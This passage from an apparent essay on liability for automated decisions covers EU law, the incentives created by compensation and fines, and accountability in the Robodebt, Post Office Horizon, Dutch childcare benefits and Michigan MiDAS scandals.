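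These advantages would be of little use to the refused tenant. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. She might have a claim if the refusal led to a diagnosed illness, but she would still have to persuade a court that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, a test that is hard to apply to a benefits score. To claim the £3,000, she would have to rely on other law. The European Union left national claims based on contract or fault in place, and data protection law allows compensation for harm caused by breaches of its rules.

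The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, would have come closer to her situation. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.

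The AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, could help claimants indirectly. Its duties for high-risk systems include testing, technical documentation and automatic logs. A company that ignored these duties would find it harder to argue that it had been careful, and the logs could help a claimant reconstruct a decision. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley reports took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

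### What compensation and fines can change

Liability can encourage care as well as compensate victims. Even under strict liability, a company that tests its agent thoroughly should have to pay less often than one that doesn't, because its agent will make fewer harmful mistakes. *The Business Times* overlooks this when it warns that strict liability may weaken the incentive to take care because both companies face the same exposure. Suppose testing costs the housing office £20,000 a year and prevents 60 wrong refusals that would each cost a tenant £1,000. If the office has to compensate every wrongly refused tenant, testing saves it £60,000 in compensation, which is £40,000 more than the testing costs.

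The incentive to test weakens when victims don't claim. If only one in ten of those 60 tenants sued successfully, testing would save the office £6,000, less than the tests would cost. Testing would pay for itself only if at least a third of the tenants won compensation. Real claim rates may be low. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* cites experts who think there have been few lawsuits over hiring software partly because many applicants don't know that employers use it.

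People who do sue may be unable to get the evidence they need. In *Mobley*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold the results of its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she refused to make Workday produce its customers' data about applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. In November Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't record it.

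Keeping the tests secret has some benefit, because a company that had to hand every result to its opponents might stop testing. But Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing to protect the results from disclosure, so the best evidence of discrimination may routinely stay out of court.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service, but not the model's version, its instructions or the thresholds applied. An organisation may therefore be legally bound to explain a decision that it can't reconstruct. Courts could give companies a reason to keep these records by holding missing ones against a defendant, as the Canadian tribunal did in the bereavement fare case.

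Contracts can move the cost of harm away from whoever could have prevented it. Suppose the vendor's contract limits what it owes the housing office to one year's fee of £30,000, and a fault in the model costs 300 tenants £1,000 each. If the office compensates them all, it can recover only a tenth of the £300,000 from the vendor. The limit leaves the tenants no worse off, but it gives the vendor, which alone can repair the model, much less reason to do so. But if the vendor had to pay for everything, the office would have less reason to check the decisions.

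Victims also cannot collect compensation if the liable party is unknown or insolvent. For over a week, no one could have served a claim on the operator of the OpenClaw agent, because no one knew who it was. A vendor with few assets can go bankrupt after one large judgment, leaving its victims in much the same position as if they had sued an underfunded AI "person". Compulsory insurance would help with insolvency, and insurers might charge careless vendors more.

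Regulators can impose fines when victims don't sue, but only if they detect the violation and choose to pursue it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools allows penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation, but Mills reports that in December 2025 state auditors found fault with its enforcement. In April 2025 the president ordered American federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Chang 2026). Private lawsuits such as Mobley's matter more as a result. A fine based on worldwide turnover, like the one Uber is contesting, is harder to dismiss as an ordinary business expense.

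Financial penalties work least well against public bodies, which have no shareholders to bear the loss. A fine on the housing office comes from taxpayers or from the budget for other tenants, and the director's salary stays the same. The office may even profit from its mistakes. If it wrongly refuses 300 tenants who are owed £2,000 each, it saves £600,000. If 30 of them appeal and each receives the £2,000 plus £500 in compensation, the office pays £75,000 and keeps £525,000. An order to reopen the other 270 cases would cost it a further £540,000, which would remove the saving and go to the people it had refused.

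## Who answered for four large failures

In four large failures, public bodies used software to accuse people of owing or stealing money, and many of those people had done nothing wrong. The four are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Courts and inquiries have since collected enough evidence to check who knew about the errors, who had to explain them, and whether the software was what made it hard to hold anyone to account.

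### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australians on working-age benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because the size of each payment depended on them. Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, compared these reports with the tax office's annual figures. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the software divided a person's annual pay equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If the person had reported less than that share for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked them to show that they hadn't under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

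Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, or A$26,000 in all, and then stops work to study. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a student payment of A$500 each fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, students can earn A$400 a fortnight without penalty and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would lose A$300 of each payment, so the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$300, or A$3,900, even though she owes nothing.

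Another student who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and reported none of it while on benefits, would owe exactly A$3,900. Both students' tax records show A$26,000, so their cases look identical in the annual data. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits have irregular work. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips more than five years old.

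The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a real case much like the first student's. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for half a financial year before she began studying, and the calculation spread her wages over the whole year, a mistake that people could see without access to the code. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about averaging in 2017, though he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had found it hard to believe the government was doing it.

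Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. In November 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, continued to develop the proposal. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015, based on a document that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

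Public criticism grew in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation that should have stopped the scheme. The Ombudsman rightly asked whether the system was lawful, but relied on the people under investigation for the answer. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice, and in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law.

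Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases. Those first-level decisions were not public, and the department could accept each defeat, cancel that person's debt and continue the scheme. Amato's 2019 test case in the Federal Court led the government to admit that the method was unlawful. The Solicitor-General also advised that September that it was unlawful, nearly five years after the first warning.

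### What happened to the Robodebt officials

Many people eventually had to explain themselves, but far fewer were penalized. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. The Commission named two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each led the Department of Human Services. It found that Campbell had restarted averaging in August 2017, when she knew or ought to have known that the debts might be inaccurate. Leon had told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain", and later failed to inform her minister promptly of the Solicitor-General's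 advice.

Neither could receive a penalty, because Australian law doesn't allow sanctions against public servants who have left. Eight of the 12 had left the public service. If they apply for government work within five years, they have to disclose the finding when asked. For those still employed, the recommended penalties included two demotions, three fines and a pay cut. One person retired before the penalty took effect. The taskforce thought dismissal might well have been the right penalty for some of those who had left.

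The taskforce also found that very senior leaders repeatedly blamed colleagues, superiors and even junior staff. It described its sanctions as restorative, intended to improve future conduct rather than to punish. That aim is reasonable for people still in their jobs, but it does little for the public when the people involved have retired.

The anti-corruption inquiry took even longer. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner then took over, and the NACC (2026) published the result on 11 March.

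It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

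The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that criminal courts can't use key admissions the two made to investigators, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Monash Lens notes that anti-corruption bodies can force people to answer questions, but prosecutors can't use the answers against them. Using this power gave the commission a full explanation but made punishment less likely.

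Morrison was the minister responsible for social services when Cabinet approved the scheme. The royal commission faulted him for letting Cabinet be misled, but the anti-corruption commission decided that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the decision as clearing him. The Monash Lens article objects that ministers can avoid responsibility for their policies by saying that nobody advised them of a problem. It is hard to show that a minister who asks no questions was dishonest, but it might be much easier to show that he was careless.

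Victims of the robodebt scheme got their money back. The scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million and drop A$400 million of demands, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 each for 400,000 people.

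The royal commission then uncovered evidence of what officials had known, which the earlier settlement hadn't taken into account. As a result, on 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The payments are due before the end of 2026, more than eleven years after the scheme began, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion.

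### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office used figures from the Horizon computer system to decide whom to pursue for money, although Horizon did not decide who was entitled to it. Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999, the Post Office had them use Horizon, which the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied. Horizon recorded each sale, withdrawal and delivery of cash and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as a debt, and often as evidence of theft or false accounting.

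Horizon's figure was sometimes wrong. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, a fault caused Horizon to record a single £8,000 cash delivery four times. The branch appeared to have received £32,000 and to be £24,000 short. Faults of this sort were intermittent, and subpostmasters couldn't examine Fujitsu's records to find them.

The Post Office Horizon scandal involved about 1,000 prosecutions. The Post Office brought most of them itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

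Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first part of a public inquiry's report on the Post Office's Horizon system in July 2025. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, he found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had "bugs, errors and defects" and that Post Office officials should have known. Both organisations nevertheless "maintained a fiction" that its data were accurate. The article reports that 236 people went to prison and that the inquiry linked 13 suicides to the scandal.

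In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office brought few new cases after that, but the people already convicted did not see the advice until 2020.

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. More than 500 eventually sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Post Office spent £100 million of public money on the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on the subpostmasters' legal costs.

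Wider redress came after a television drama made the scandal famous in January 2024. Parliament passed a law that year to quash convictions, and *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (The Justice Gap, 2026) reports that the law had overturned 611. The article also cites a parliamentary committee's report from March 2026, which found that fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days to issue, against a target of 30. Claims that needed a full assessment took 450 days. The position had improved by October. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the authorities had settled 87 per cent of claims, redress had passed £1.7 billion, and people had until the following summer to apply.

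Taxpayers have paid for this. Fujitsu had paid nothing by May 2026, although its European head told MPs in January 2024 that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute. Devlin's *Fujitsu refuses to say how much money it will pay* reports that the company had set no money aside and would decide on a sum only after seeing the inquiry's findings. In June a committee of MPs urged the company to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The inquiry's final report was still unpublished at the end of November 2026, and UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case* says it is expected early in 2027.

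The criminal investigation has been slower still. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* explains that police began in 2020 to assess possible perjury by Fujitsu staff and opened an investigation in November 2021. A national operation followed in 2024. In May 2026 its commander warned that without more money and twice the staff it could fall up to five years behind.

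By the end of November the police were concentrating on 15 suspects from a pool of more than 50 people, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they had 135 investigators and hoped to have 200 by April 2027. The police had aimed to send files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, but they won't set a new timetable until they have studied the inquiry's report. Prosecutors have yet to decide whether to charge anyone. One senior figure, the former chief executive Paula Vennells, received a public penalty when she lost her CBE in 2024.

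Much like the pilots and nurses in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, the subpostmasters took the blame for a system they hadn't chosen and couldn't inspect. Unlike the pilots, most subpostmasters had made no mistake.

### The Dutch risk model and the Dutch rules

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, much of the harm came from rules that people applied after a model had scored the applications. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks the amount later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect. The model gave new applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

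The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and called this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high. If earlier staff had examined foreign parents more strictly than others, they would also have found more of those parents' mistakes, and the model would have learned that pattern from the labels.

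A different set of decisions determined what happened to parents after a check. The authority treated the benefit as all or nothing. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €8,000 of it, but the parents could prove they had paid only €9,500. Under a proportionate rule, they would have kept 80 per cent of €9,500, or €7,600, and repaid €400. The authority would reclaim the full €8,000. It could also label parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refuse them a normal payment plan.

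Officials found some of the worst-treated families without the model. A fraud team investigating childminding agencies stopped payments in 2014 to hundreds of parents who used one agency in Eindhoven, though it had little evidence against them as individuals. Removing nationality from the model would not have helped these families. A proportionate recovery rule would have made wrongful selection by the model much less disastrous, though the model would still have been discriminatory.

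In March 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August. Parliament did not see Palmen's memo until October 2020. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had for years upheld the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so parents could lose even on final appeal. It changed its position only in October 2019.

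In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called what had happened an unprecedented injustice. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. The resignation was a political sanction, but a brief one for Rutte, who won the election and led the next government.

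In January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, so the money stayed within the state. At the end of 2020, the government had announced a payment of at least €30,000 for each wronged parent. It has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, but in 2025 many were still waiting for a decision on losses beyond that payment.

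### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When an employer reported wages by the quarter, MiDAS could spread the pay evenly over the weeks of that quarter, which produced false discrepancies, as Robodebt's averaging did.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had intended to deceive the agency. Claimants had ten days to reply. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without a human looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. It collected by taking wages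 and tax refunds.

Failing to reply to a question is weak evidence that a person meant to deceive, and it is no evidence if the person never saw the question. Claimants and their lawyers sued the agency in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August.

MiDAS is the only one of the four systems with a directly measured error rate. In its first review, the agency re-examined 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent. When it had finished in 2017, the results were as follows:

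- Of 40,195 findings that the system had made alone, about 85 per cent were wrong.
- Of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, about 44 per cent were wrong.

Together these come to roughly 44,000 false findings of fraud among 62,784, or 70 per cent. "Wrong" here means the evidence did not support fraud. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. The lower error rate for cases with human involvement suggests staff caught some errors, although they may also have handled easier cases. Even so, almost half the findings with human involvement were wrong, so the office could hardly cite human review as a safeguard.

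The agency refunded about $21 million. Claimants also brought a class action in September 2015, and the state argued that they had sued too late and had no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the argument about lateness in 2019. In July 2022 it ruled four to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to a fair procedure. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The agency's director moved to another post in 2017, but no official is known to have been prosecuted or to have paid damages personally.

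### The four cases side by side

| Case | What the software did | Early warning, and when the practice ended | Consequences for individuals | What victims received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged annual pay to infer unreported income | Legal advice in November 2014; ended November 2019 | Demotions, fines and reprimands for current staff; two findings of serious corruption, no prosecution | Refunds and A$112 million from 2020; A$475 million more approved in 2026 |
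| Horizon | Calculated how much cash each branch should hold, sometimes wrongly | Press reports in 2009, legal advice in 2013; prosecutions ended by 2015 | One honour withdrawn; 15 police suspects, no charging decisions | 611 convictions quashed under the 2024 law; more than £1.7 billion by October 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications for risk, partly by nationality | Internal memo and Ombudsman's report in 2017; court changed the rule in October 2019 | Government resigned in 2021; no criminal investigation of the tax authority | At least €30,000 per recognised parent, announced in 2020 |
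| MiDAS | Flagged discrepancies and recorded fraud automatically | Federal lawsuit in April 2015; automatic findings ended that August | Director moved to another post | About $21 million in refunds; $20 million settlement in 2022 |

Unpredictable machine behaviour was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. Robodebt applied the same division to everybody, and its results were predictable enough that Amato could see at once how it had reached hers. MiDAS followed fixed steps. Horizon came closest to being unpredictable, because its bugs were intermittent and subpostmasters couldn't reproduce them, but Fujitsu's staff knew the bugs existed. The Dutch model had learned its own weights, and the officials who used it couldn't see how it worked, but people chose to include nationality and reclaimed the whole €8,000.

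Concealment was central in two cases. Officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and the Post Office did not disclose evidence that could have freed people. Concealment also played a part in the Dutch case, where parliament did not see Palmen's memo for more than three years. There is less sign of it in Michigan, where the agency seems to have trusted the system and then fought the claims.

Divided authority mattered in at least three of the four failures. Responsibility for Robodebt was split between a department that made policy and one that carried it out, and responsibility for Horizon was split between an owner and a supplier. In the Netherlands, the legislature wrote a strict law, the tax authority read it strictly, and the highest court approved that reading, so each could blame another. Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands" describes these arrangements well, although most of the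 people involved could have contacted one another.

In all four cases, a forum acted late. This delay is hard to separate from the other causes, because a court or ombudsman that receives false information will usually be slow to reach the right answer. Michigan's agency stopped its automatic findings within months of the federal lawsuit, but compensation took another seven years. An agency only has to admit that a practice doesn't work to stop it, while compensating people for it raises the question of who is liable.

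### Whether blame disappeared or people pushed it away

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that absorbs blame for an organisation's decisions. The organisation hands a decision to a rule book, a procedure or a computer system, so that nobody a victim can reach made the decision or can change it. An airline passenger whose flight has been cancelled can shout at the person at the desk, who has no power over the schedule, but the complaint never reaches anyone who does. Davies is as concerned about lost information as about fairness, because managers who never hear complaints can't learn from them.

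Behind an accountability sink there are usually people who deserve blame, or at least owe an explanation, but a procedure separates them from the victims. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed. MiDAS closely fits the description of a sink. A claimant might face a questionnaire, then a demand, then a deduction from wages without meeting an official who had looked at the file. Part of the blame for Robodebt disappeared in the same way, because a minister could rely on advice and an official could rely on another department.

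The idea fits the later years of Robodebt and Horizon less well. By 2017 the complaints about averaging had reached the head of the department, and by 2013 the Post Office had received written advice about its witness. People had the information and decided not to act on it or pass it on. Redesigning a procedure so that complaints reach senior managers would help an organisation that doesn't know it is wrong much more than one that does.

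The software still made a difference in all four cases, mainly through scale. Australian officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff reviewed about 20,000 suspicious cases a year. At its height in 2016, the automated scheme sent about that many notices a week. Courts also considered Horizon's figures more reliable than a subpostmaster's word. It would take a very large number of mistaken officials to make 40,000 false findings of fraud in under two years.

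These four cases are a poor sample for judging how often unpredictable machines are the problem. They are famous because journalists, lawyers and victims managed to expose them, and some errors are much easier to expose than others. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show that averaging was wrong. A subpostmaster who had stolen nothing at least knew that the accusation was false. But a tenant who is wrongly refused by a trained model may never learn that the refusal was an error, or that 300 other tenants had the same experience.

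Three of the four systems also used fixed rules or ordinary accounting, and all of them began before 2016. They provide little evidence about AI agents, which barely existed then. All four belonged to public bodies or, in the Post Office's case, a state-owned company, so parliaments and inquiries could demand their documents. A private company that made similar mistakes might settle confidentially with the victims who complained, and would then not appear in a comparison like this one.
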